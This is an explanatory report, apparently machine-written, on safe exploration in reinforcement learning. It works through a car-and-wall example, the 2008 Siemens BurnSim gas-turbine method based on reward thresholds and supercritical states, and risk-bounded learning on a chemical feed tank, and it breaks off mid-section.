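# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: unsafe actions defined by reward thresholds and by unavoidable later harm

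## Why learning by trial and error can do damage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and observing what follows, without being shown the right answers. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots and industrial controllers. It can do damage because the agent normally has to take an action at least once to learn what it does, and some actions break things or hurt people. Research on safe exploration tries to let agents learn without doing such damage. Researchers must first define which actions count as unsafe, and their definitions differ considerably.

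### A car and a wall

In a simple example, an agent drives a car on a straight road that ends at a wall. Once a second it chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and over that second the speed rises by 5 metres per second, stays the same or falls by 5. The state consists of the gap to the wall and the speed, which are all that matters for what happens next. Each step from one state to the next is called a transition and has a reward, which is the number of metres the car covers in that second, or −100 if it reaches the wall and the trip ends.

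A Markov decision process is a model of this kind. It describes a decision problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. On this road, every action has one certain result, but on ice, the same press of the brake could lead to several next states, each with its own probability. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with a given probability.

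The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come. A reward usually counts for less the further off it lies:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number, usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two seconds away counts for 0.81 of its face value. A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

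V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R is the expected reward for action a in state s, P is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The expression in brackets is the value of a single action, which textbooks write as Q(s, a).

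Now put the car 40 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, with γ = 0.9.

| Action | Reward now | Gap afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 17.5 | 22.5 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | −45.5 |
| Hold speed | 15 | 25 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 34.1 |
| Brake | 12.5 | 27.5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 32.9 |

Accelerating earns the most reward in the first second, and it is the only choice that makes a crash certain. A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, a formula that Fraichard (2007) applies to a point robot on a line in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, and the wall is 22.5 metres away. The agent can still earn a good reward of 20 in the next second by holding the car's speed, but the car will hit the wall whatever the agent does.

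The Bellman equation propagates the −100 back to earlier states. One second before the crash, every action ends in the wall, so the value of that state is −100. The state before it has a value of 20 + 0.9 × (−100) = −70, so accelerating at 40 metres has a value of 17.5 + 0.9 × (−70) = −45.5. An agent that knew these values would not accelerate there.

In this example, the penalty for a crash is 100 at any speed, so the highest-value action in the doomed state is to hold speed rather than brake. The reward reflects differences in harm only if the designer includes them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, accelerating has a value of 18.5 and holding speed has a value of 16.3, so even an agent with perfect knowledge would choose to drive into the wall, because the later crash is so heavily discounted.

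### Why the agent has to try things

A beginner has no such table. It has estimates of Q, perhaps all zero, and it improves each estimate by taking that action. If it always took the action that looked best, it might settle on a mediocre one and never find out about the alternatives. So it has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Q-learning, a standard method that corrects one estimate after every step, comes with a proof that it finds the best policy, but the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the action that ends in the wall on this road.

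The crudest way to explore is to choose at random. ε-greedy exploration takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent will still accelerate at 40 metres on one visit in thirty on average, even when every value in its table is already right. Over a hundred visits, it has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, takes more account of how the actions compare. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the "temperature" T sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, according to the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation*, an action valued two lower than another is chosen about 14 per cent as often. This protects a car with a correct table, where the values lie some 80 apart. It does little for a beginner, whose estimate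 for accelerating looks no worse than the rest until the damage has happened, and usually for some time after. According to the same chapter, a state looks bad only once all its actions look bad. If estimates start at zero and each new experience simply replaces the old estimate, Q-learning needs at least ten trips into the wall before its estimate for accelerating at 40 metres turns negative, because the agent has to try all three actions in each doomed state and then pass through again before the negative value moves back one step.

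Other methods give untried actions high initial value estimates so that the agent will seek them out. This optimism speeds up learning where mistakes do little harm, but here it steers the car towards actions whose effects are unknown. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes an agent can recover from any error. Some of this work bounds the rewards, so that no single mistake can lose too much reward. Some resets the environment after each attempt, or assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under those conditions, an agent can try everything and make up the losses later. A real car can't be reset to the start of the road after a crash, as a simulated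 one can.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Unlike with some of the other problems, harm can happen here even when the designer has written down the right objective, because the agent acts before it knows enough. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

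Amodei and colleagues also considered hard-coding rules against catastrophes, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which they thought unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Training in a simulator removes much of the danger, but they expected that some real-world exploration would always remain, since a simulator cannot capture every complex situation. The problem persists ten years later. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) report that methods with proofs of safety often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to keep the agent safe while it learns. They offer a method meant to handle complex tasks and keep the agent safe as it learns, starting from a cautious policy that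 engineers prepared beforehand.

### What counts as harm, and how far back to trace it

A definition of an unsafe action has to specify which outcomes are harmful and how far back from the harm to look for the action responsible. These are separate questions, because people can agree that the car hitting the wall is the harm and still disagree about whether the unsafe action was the last one before the impact or the acceleration two seconds earlier.

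The simplest way to define harm is through the reward. A designer sets a reward threshold τ, and any transition with a reward below it counts as damage. For the car, any τ between −100 and 0 counts only the crash as damage. Other researchers define harm separately from reward. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a separate safety function and treats a state as unsafe when the function exceeds a known limit. Wendl and colleagues give the agent a cost alongside the reward and require the expected discounted cost to stay within a budget. Because this limits only an average, any budget above zero still leaves room for a rare accident. The advantage of a separate cost is that the agent cannot offset a crash with the reward for a fast trip.

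Liaw and Plaut also distinguish safety as a constraint from safety as part of the reward. They add that when reward is the only objective, an irreparable error is either a reward that is negative without limit or a "trap" state that the agent can never leave and in which the rewards are poor.

One way to judge whether an action is safe is to look a single step ahead. *SafeAdapt* (2026) counts an action as safe only if the next state is certain to be safe. This rule allows no risk at the next step but ignores what happens after it. If the crash is the only unsafe state in the car example, all three actions pass at 40 metres. At 22.5 metres and 20 metres per second, holding speed and braking still pass, but a second later no action does. The designer can fix this by also listing as unsafe the states from which a crash is unavoidable, but then somebody has to work out which states those are.

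*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) centres its definition of safety on whether later harm can still be avoided. The engineer lists the states that count as violations. A state is "irrecoverable" if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it reaches one. A figure in the paper shows a car that has not hit a pedestrian but can no longer avoid doing so, even if it brakes at once. Other papers use different terms, so this report uses "state of unavoidable harm" for any state that has not failed yet but from which no policy can guarantee avoiding harm. An action can be unsafe because it causes harm directly or because it leads to such a state, and only the direct kind shows up in the immediate reward.

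Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps, so an agent with an accurate model can find the danger by looking that far ahead. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would take knowledge of how the system moves. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, looking four seconds ahead is enough, because that is how long it takes to stop.

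That limit holds only if the wall is stationary. Fraichard shows that if the obstacle moves towards the car at speed w, the distance needed grows to (v + w)²/2a, because the car must stop and then reverse as fast as the obstacle approaches. For a car at 15 metres per second and an obstacle at 5, that is 40 metres instead of 22.5, so the car would have no spare distance even at the starting position in the table. He argues that with moving obstacles no finite horizon is enough in general, because a collision that is already certain may be arbitrarily far in the future.

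### Where the idea of unavoidable harm came from

Reinforcement learning researchers first addressed rare disasters by changing the agent's objective. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) proposed choosing the policy with the best worst-case return, and gave a version of Q-learning that does so. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximizes expected return would choose the first policy, gaining 1 on average but risking a return 266 lower than the second policy's.

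Judging actions by their worst case is a harsh standard, though. If every available action carries a tiny chance of disaster, the standard doesn't help an agent choose between them. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) called it typically too restrictive in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. García and Fernández describe a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which an agent that learned by Heger's method beside a simulated cliff was extremely pessimistic.

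Roboticists approached the problem through the physics of motion. The 2004 paper *Inevitable collision states* defined an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a large wall. He notes that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, and that for complicated systems there is no practical way to tell accurately whether a state lies in it.

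Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable trouble. He found that every method could steer into an inevitable collision. His explanation, which he admits is provocative, was that the people around the robots had been avoiding them. In crowded places, a strict test that rules out every state from which a collision is inevitable excludes so many states that a robot has to stop and wait too often. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues therefore replaced certainty of collision with an estimated probability in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*.

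Control theory has a version of the same idea that starts from the safe states. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book of that name, concerns the states from which a system can remain within given limits forever. The set of those states is called the viability kernel. In any state within the limits but outside the kernel, failure is unavoidable, although it has not yet happened. Hans and colleagues brought this kind of reasoning into reinforcement learning in a 2008 paper, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their own definitions resemble the ones in it.

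## A gas turbine: fatal rewards and states that lead to them inevitably

Hans, Schneegaß and two colleagues, all then at Siemens in Munich, published *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* in 2008. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to run industrial plants, and their test case was a gas turbine. To run a turbine well, an agent needs data from many operating conditions, including some that operators normally avoid, and a mistake in those conditions can damage an expensive machine.

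They found little to build on in earlier work on risk. They pointed out that methods such as Heger's worst-case learning reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning when every action has a certain result. These methods also either assumed that the designer already knew how the system behaves or tolerated undesirable states during learning. The one exception they knew of was apprenticeship learning, in which the agent starts from the example of a teacher who must act safely and preferably close to the optimum.

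### Nine definitions

Hans and colleagues start from a single number, the reward threshold τ, and work up to a definition of a safe policy:

1. A transition is fatal if its reward is less than τ.
2. An action is fatal in a given state if, with positive probability, it produces a fatal transition.
3. A state is supercritical if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
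4. An action is supercritical if, with positive probability, it leads to a supercritical state.
5. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one of the available actions is fatal or supercritical.
6. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but leads, with positive probability, to a critical state.
7. A state is safe if it is neither supercritical nor critical.
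8. An action is safe if it is not fatal, supercritical or critical.
9. A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and, from every critical state, brings the system to a safe state in a finite number of steps, none of them fatal.

If τ is −50 in the earlier car example, only the crash is fatal. At 40 metres from the wall and 15 metres per second, accelerating is a supercritical action, because the car can no longer stop afterwards. It is not a fatal action, because it earns 17.5 and the crash comes two seconds later. The state is critical because it allows this supercritical action. Holding speed and braking are both critical actions, because accelerating once after either of them would still make a crash unavoidable. After two seconds of braking, the car reaches a safe state, 20 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second, where no single action can make a crash unavoidable.

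In their survey, García and Fernández summarise the scheme as one in which an action is unsafe if it leads to a fatal transition. This summary omits the supercritical states, so it covers only harm one step ahead.

The words "with positive probability" make the definitions very strict. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal transition counts as fatal, just like one that is certain to cause it. If every action in every state had such a chance, every state would be supercritical. Heger's worst-case standard has the same problem. For systems like that, other researchers limit the probability of harm.

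A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding harm, even if the best policy would avoid it 99 times out of 100. A patent on the same method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), instead uses "hypercritical" for a state from which every policy leads to a fatal transition at some point. The two definitions cover the same states if every action has one certain result, but they can differ if results are uncertain. For example, a car on an icy road with a fair chance of stopping in time, but no guarantee, is in a supercritical state according to the paper and arguably not in a hypercritical one according to the patent.

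An agent can explore a problem safely only if at least one safe policy exists and the agent starts in a safe state. A safe policy may not exist even when there are safe states, because every action in a safe state may be critical, and then no policy can be safe under the ninth definition. Even when both conditions hold, ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are unsafe because they choose actions partly at random.

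### A turbine that hums

Operators want as much power from a gas turbine as they can get. At high output, though, the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. Hans and colleagues built a small simulator of this problem, which they called BurnSim. Its state has two numbers, the fuel supply f (from 0 up to just below 1) and the humming h (0 or more). At each step the agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it as it is or increase it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel supply, the new humming h′ and the reward r are:

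h′ = max(2·f′·h, f′/5)

r = 4·f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The humming grows with every step when the fuel supply is above 0.5, stays the same at 0.5, and shrinks to a floor of f′/5 below 0.5. The reward rises with the square of the fuel and falls with the square of the humming above that floor. The threshold τ is −1.

Holding the fuel at 0.5 with the humming at its floor of 0.1 earns exactly 1 per step. Holding the fuel any higher would make the humming grow without limit. The best policy averages 1.166 per step, so it has to repeatedly raise the fuel for a few steps to collect high rewards, then lower it before the humming grows too large.

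Suppose an action brings the turbine to a fuel supply of 0.95 with a humming of 1.0. (This is a hypothetical state, since the turbine cannot actually get to 0.95 with so little humming.) The agent earns 3.58 on arrival, about three times the optimal average, and nothing in that number suggests trouble. Here is what happens if it then cuts the fuel as fast as it can:

| Steps after arrival | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
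|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.06 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7.34 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 10.28 | −2.15 |

The fifth step is fatal, and no other sequence of actions would have avoided a fatal transition. The fuel can fall by only 0.05 at a time, so every retreat has to pass through 0.90, 0.85 and so on down to 0.5. On the way, the humming grows by a factor of at least

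1.8 × 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0 ≈ 17.6

Any pause at a fuel supply above 0.5 makes the humming grow further, and it grows forever if the agent never retreats. At a fuel supply of 0.5, the reward falls below −1 once the humming exceeds 0.1 + 5√2, or about 7.17. The turbine can therefore escape from 0.95 only if its humming there is at most 7.17/17.6, or about 0.41. The reward on arrival at 0.95 would stay at or above −1 with a humming of up to about 10.9, some 27 times that limit.

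The exact position of the threshold has little effect here, far less than how far back the designer traces the harm. Moving τ from −1 to −2 raises the true limit at 0.95 only from 0.41 to 0.50.

The same calculation works at other fuel levels. Raising the fuel from zero without a pause gives the lowest possible humming at each level, because any delay above 0.5 adds humming.

| Fuel | Lowest humming the turbine can arrive with | Highest humming it can still retreat from | Highest humming the reward alone allows |
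|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 6.52 | 7.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.18 | 8.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 9.59 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 10.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 10.48 |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.41 | 10.93 |

At 0.85 the turbine can still avoid a fatal outcome if the agent cuts the fuel at once. Keeping it at 0.85 for one more step would push the humming to 1.67, above the limit of 1.24. At 0.90 a fatal outcome is already unavoidable, however the turbine reached that level. In the patent, Hans and colleagues give the example of a turbine at 0.95 with a humming of 3.35. The reward on reaching that state is about 3.2, but even if the agent reduces the fuel immediately, the humming climbs to 59.14 and the reward drops to −138.45.

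### How the agent tells a safe action from an unsafe one

The agent in the paper does not know these equations, so it cannot work out the table in advance and needs some way to judge an action it has never tried. Hans and colleagues give it a safety function and a backup policy.

The backup policy is a cautious rule that brings the system back to familiar, safe states. Many plants already have a controller that can do this. The policy prescribed for BurnSim increases the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and otherwise decreases it. This keeps the fuel in the region where humming dies away.

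The safety function predicts the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. Each time the agent tries a new action and then follows the backup policy, it records the state, the action and the lowest reward along the way. It fits the safety function to these records and uses it to estimate the lowest reward for actions it has not yet tried. If the estimate is below τ, the agent does not take the action.

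Suppose the turbine is at a fuel supply of 0.80 with a humming of 0.58. If the agent increases the fuel to 0.85 and then retreats, the lowest reward on the way back is about −0.23, which is acceptable. One more increase, to 0.90, would bring the lowest reward down to about −10.8. The agent has to use what it has recorded at lower fuel levels to predict that this second increase is unacceptable, because it cannot try the increase to find out.

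For this the agent uses a local quadratic fit, the quadratic function of fuel and humming that best matches the ten most similar records. BurnSim suits this method unusually well because, near the danger limit, the lowest reward on the retreat is a quadratic function of the humming for a given fuel level and action. That reward changes much more sharply with the fuel level, however, since the humming grows about 5.8-fold on the retreat from a fuel level of 0.85, 9.8-fold from 0.90 and 17.6-fold from 0.95.

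A state is supercritical if no policy could avoid harm from it, whereas the safety function estimates whether the agent's particular backup policy would avoid harm. A poor backup policy therefore makes the agent too cautious, so it collects less data but does no damage. Errors in the fit are more worrying, because if the estimate for an untried action is too high, the agent takes the action and may enter a supercritical state. Hans and colleagues say only that the method works if the estimator extrapolates well enough, and they give no bound on its error.

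### Learning the backup policy

Where a plant has no safe controller, the agent has to learn a backup policy from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning will not do, because a policy with the highest total reward may still pass through a fatal transition on the way. Hans and colleagues therefore changed the Bellman equation so that the policy makes the lowest reward to come as high as possible:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

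s′ ranges over all the states that could follow. For each one, the inner minimum takes the lower of the reward for getting there and the highest minimum reward achievable from there on. The outer minimum then takes the lowest of these values across all possible next states. The formula has no sum or discount factor, so a disaster ten steps away counts as much as an immediate one. For the increase from 0.80 to 0.85 above, the immediate reward is about 2.86 and the highest achievable minimum afterwards is −0.23, so Q is −0.23.

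In a finite model, the correct solution of this equation matches the definitions exactly. An action with Q below τ is fatal or supercritical, and a state in which every action has Q below τ is supercritical. Control theorists use a recursion of the same form in reachability analysis to find the states from which a vehicle can still be saved.

The equation also has solutions that don't help the agent choose an action. On the road with the wall, for example, no reward is below −100. If Q is −1,000 for every state and action, the right-hand side is the lower of some reward and −1,000, which is always −1,000, so the equation holds. The same is true for any other constant at or below the lowest reward. The ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor below 1 does not have this problem in a finite model, because it has only one solution.

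BurnSim's rewards have no lower limit, so its meaningless solution is minus infinity. In the patent, Hans and colleagues avoid this by starting every value at plus infinity. On the first pass through the equation, the minimum is then the actual reward. The second pass gives the lowest reward over two steps, the third over three, and so on. Each value therefore falls only to the level of an actual reward.

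The patent also differs from the paper in how it treats randomness. It maximises the expected value of the lowest reward, whereas the equation above uses the worst possible next state. BurnSim is deterministic, so the experiments could not show the difference. In a system with randomness, a policy that maximises an expected value could accept a small risk of a fatal transition in return for a better average, which is not safe under the ninth definition.

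### Exploring by levels

Hans and colleagues considered the problem essentially solved once they had a safety function and a backup policy, but as a further precaution they widened the explored area gradually. The starting state has level 0. When the agent tries a new action and reaches a new state, that state's level is one higher than the previous state's. New states reached while following the backup policy keep the previous state's level, because following that policy should not make things any less safe. The agent tries every action that the safety function permits at one level before it moves on to the next.

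This order helps the safety function because the agent collects many records nearby before it judges an action slightly further out. It also means the agent must be able to return to any state where it still has actions to try. Hans and colleagues tested two ways of finding the route back.

The first method is to build a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the next point, and then search it for a path. This only works if an action always has the same result in a given state and there are few states. To limit the number of states, the humming was rounded to the nearest 1/50 after each step inside the simulator. This changes the problem itself, and the patent acknowledges that it can't be done to a real turbine.

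The second method leaves the simulator unchanged and groups similar states into clusters, so that humming values of 0.1239 and 0.1277 at the same fuel level both count as 0.12. The agent then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster and 0 otherwise. This method can also handle random results, but two states in one cluster may behave differently. This violates the requirement of a Markov decision process that the current state contain everything that matters for what happens next.

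### Two experiments and a smaller map

In the first experiment, the agent used the prescribed backup policy and searched the map for its routes. In the second, it used clusters and a backup policy learnt from a teacher's demonstration of 324 transitions. Actions that the teacher had never tried got a value of minus infinity, so the backup policy could not choose them. In states that the teacher had never visited, the backup policy took the action it would take in the most similar state from the demonstration.

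Neither agent caused a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that was safe to explore. The first needed about 52,000 steps and the second about 98,000. Hans and colleagues then computed control policies for the turbine from the collected data, using two standard methods. Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation directly, and neural fitted Q-iteration trains a neural network to estimate Q.

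| Method used on the collected data | Average reward, prescribed backup and map search | Average reward, learnt backup and clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Best possible policy | 1.166 | 1.166 |

So the agents could gather the data for an optimal policy without any damage to the turbine. The second agent explored a smaller area, though, because in many states the teacher's demonstration contained only one action, and not the best one. The policy learnt from it could only repeat that action, so it reduced the humming more slowly than the prescribed controller did. Rewards during retreats were therefore lower, and the safety function began rejecting actions earlier than necessary. The smaller area did not worsen the final result, because the optimal policy never enters the part that was left unexplored.

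A more recent paper, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), found the same trade-off between safety and coverage. Its agent switches between a policy that pursues goals and a learnt safety policy, according to set thresholds. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, high thresholds increased coverage but were catastrophic for safety.

The BurnSim results are encouraging but narrow. The simulator has only two state variables and twenty fuel levels, and its actions are deterministic. The paper describes one run of each set-up. The two set-ups differ in both the backup policy and the route-finding, so the runs can't show how much each difference contributed. The paper also has no run with ordinary exploration for comparison, although the equations make it almost certain that an agent acting at random would eventually push the fuel too high.

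### Can the reward tell us what counts as damage?

Eight definitions build on the first, so if a reward below τ does not correspond to damage, they will protect the system from the wrong thing. Using the reward is convenient because the agent already receives it. Nobody has to install a separate damage sensor or label the dangerous states, and the same records can be used both for safety and for finding a good policy.

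A reward usually combines several things. In BurnSim, it combines the benefit of high output with a penalty for humming, so a large benefit can hide a large penalty. A humming of 8 at a fuel supply of 0.5 gives a reward of about −1.5, which is fatal. The same humming at 0.95 gives about 1.17, slightly better than the best policy's average, even though the combustion chamber shakes just as hard in the simulator. This is why, in the earlier table, the highest humming that avoids a fatal reward rises with the fuel supply, while the highest humming that the turbine can retreat from falls.

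In an earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), García and Fernández make the related objection that the threshold ties risk to reward again. They compare it with an alternative that lists error states, such as a crashed helicopter or a bankrupt company, and estimates the probability of entering one. This separates harm from reward, but the agent has to visit the error states repeatedly to learn the probabilities, a requirement that Hans and colleagues at least avoid.

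A threshold also cannot detect harm that the reward leaves out, and BurnSim's reward leaves out exhaust gases. Hans's doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (2014), describes a fuller reward for real turbines. It depends on whether the turbine delivers the desired power, on its emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and on vibrations from combustion. This reward covers more kinds of harm, but a low value is harder to interpret. It might mean that vibrations are destroying the turbine, or only that the turbine is producing less power than the operator asked for.

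The Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that Siemens researchers later built to resemble industrial control problems, has the same ambiguity. *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (Hein, Udluft and colleagues, 2017) gives its reward as minus consumption minus three times fatigue. By this formula alone, a consumption of 100 with no fatigue and a consumption of 10 with a fatigue of 30 both give −100. A threshold at −90 would forbid both, although the first is only wasteful and the second involves wear on the machine. The agent can observe fatigue directly, so a designer who cared about wear could put the limit on fatigue instead.

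Small harms that add up are harder to catch. According to Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a press release about its turbine control system, strong combustion oscillations cause material fatigue and so increase wear. BurnSim has no variable for wear. If its turbine runs at a fuel supply of 0.5 with a humming of 6, the humming never dies down and the reward is about −0.39 at every step. None of these transitions is fatal, so the turbine could run like this forever without breaking the rule. In a real machine, a thousand hours of this might cause damage even if no single moment would. To catch it, the designer would have to add accumulated wear to the state and make the reward fall below τ when the wear reaches a dangerous level.

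A reward threshold still works if the designer has built the reward to fall below τ for every kind of damage and for nothing else. But a designer who can do that already knows what counts as damage and could specify it separately. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, which covers measurements on combustion engines and gas turbines, uses no reward and instead trains a classifier to tell safe measurements from unsafe ones.

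### Did the method reach a real turbine?

Hans and colleagues ended their paper by saying they aimed to apply the method to a real plant. They listed three open problems: how the version with clusters behaves when actions have random results, how to cope with many state variables, and how to estimate the error of the safety function. García and Fernández add the practical problem that exploring by levels requires the agent to store a very large number of records.

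These problems are all worse in real turbines. Hans notes in his thesis that one set of measurements usually doesn't fully describe a turbine's state, so the controller has to combine readings from several past moments. A safety function that uses only the current fuel and humming could miss later harm. The thesis is about making learnt policies more reliable and doesn't cover the 2008 method, though it lists the paper as related work.

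Reinforcement learning itself has been used on real turbines. Siemens reported in a 2017 press release that it had tested its control system on several turbine types. In one test, an expert first set a turbine by hand for the lowest nitrogen oxide emissions, and the system then cut them by another 20 per cent within two minutes. The system must learn on each turbine for a few weeks before it can make useful changes on its own. Siemens Energy's web page *GT Auto Tuner* describes a later product that continuously adjusts combustion with a policy the company trained on collected data.

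Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* reports that Siemens Energy installed this kind of controller on five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai. Power output rose by up to 3.5 megawatts per turbine, and nitrogen oxide emissions fell by up to 10 per cent. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives the number as four. Neither account mentions a safety function, a learnt backup policy or exploration by levels, so they are not evidence that the 2008 method works on a real machine.

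They do describe learning from recorded data. According to Power Progress, a turbine would have had to run for around 100 years to supply enough data for the usual methods of the time, so the engineers developed methods that need much less. Hein and colleagues, who include Udluft from the 2008 paper, consider applications where learning on the running plant would be unsafe because it requires exploration. The agent instead learns from records of past operation, and the engineers then put the finished policy on the plant.

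This removes the risk of exploring, but the agent can learn only about conditions already recorded. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017) points out that such records typically come from a safe but mediocre controller and leave large parts of the state space empty, the same parts that Hans and colleagues wanted their agent to visit. The problem they set out to solve is still open in the wider process industry. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between successful simulations and practical use, and calls for much more research before learnt controllers can be guaranteed to stay within hard safety limits.

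## A chemical feed tank: limits on the probability of harm

The nine turbine definitions leave no safe state if every action carries some chance of a fatal transition, and in a noisy plant that may well be so. Suppose that every step carries a one-in-a-million chance of failure, whatever the agent does:

P(no failure in 1,000 steps) = 0.999999^1,000 ≈ 0.999

P(no failure in 1,000,000 steps) = 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.368

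The system nearly always survives a thousand steps, yet the definitions treat it no differently from one that fails on every second step.

One could limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it. But the second line shows that the chance of survival falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so a limit on the probability of ever failing would be as unattainable as a ban. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) likewise points out that, with unbounded noise such as Gaussian noise, a high probability of safety at each moment does not secure safety in the long run, because the risk accumulates. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, that a system has some chance of staying safe for ever if and only if it has a set of states that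 no possible disturbance can push it out of. Under those conditions, a system without such a set is certain to fail eventually.

Researchers therefore usually limit the probability of harm over a fixed number of steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls guaranteeing perfect safety impractical and instead requires a high probability that an entire run of a given length is safe. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a time horizon.

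### Risk as a second value function

The idea is older than the turbine paper. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state and let the user set a limit on it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed this further and applied it to a chemical plant. They speak of error states, which are states that it is undesirable or dangerous to enter. The risk of a policy π from a state s is

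ρ(s) = P(the agent enters an error state at some point, starting from s and following π)

The user sets a maximum risk ω, and the agent looks for the highest-value policy whose risk does not exceed ω.

To learn the risk, the agent receives a cost signal alongside its reward. The cost is 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Because the run ends at the first error state, the total cost of a run is either 1 or 0, and its average over many runs is the probability of failure. Risk therefore satisfies an equation of the same kind as an ordinary value function:

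ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [ c(s′) + ρ(s′) ]

Here c(s′) is the cost of entering s′, and ρ is 0 once a run has ended. The equation has no discount factor, so a failure counts in full however late it happens, though the rewards can still be discounted. Because the cost is separate from the reward, a large profit does not offset damage in ρ.

Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two quantities into a single score, ξ·V − ρ, where V is the ordinary value, ρ is the risk, and ξ is a weight. The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, where the score depends only on risk, and raises ξ to give reward more weight as long as the resulting policy's risk stays under the ceiling.

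In a toy example, a tank must hold between 1 and 4 units of liquid; below 1 it runs dry and above 4 it overflows. At each step 1 unit usually flows in, but with probability 0.01 a surge brings 3 units instead. The controller then lets out 0, 1 or 2 units. The equipment downstream needs exactly 1 unit per step, and any other outflow earns a reward of −1. The tank now holds 2 units, and three steps remain.

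| Policy | Expected total reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let out 2 at once, then 1, but 2 whenever the level is 3 or more | −1.02 | 0.000001 |
| Let out 1, but switch to 2 if the first step brings a surge | −0.02 | 0.000199 |
| Always let out 1 | 0 | 0.000298 |

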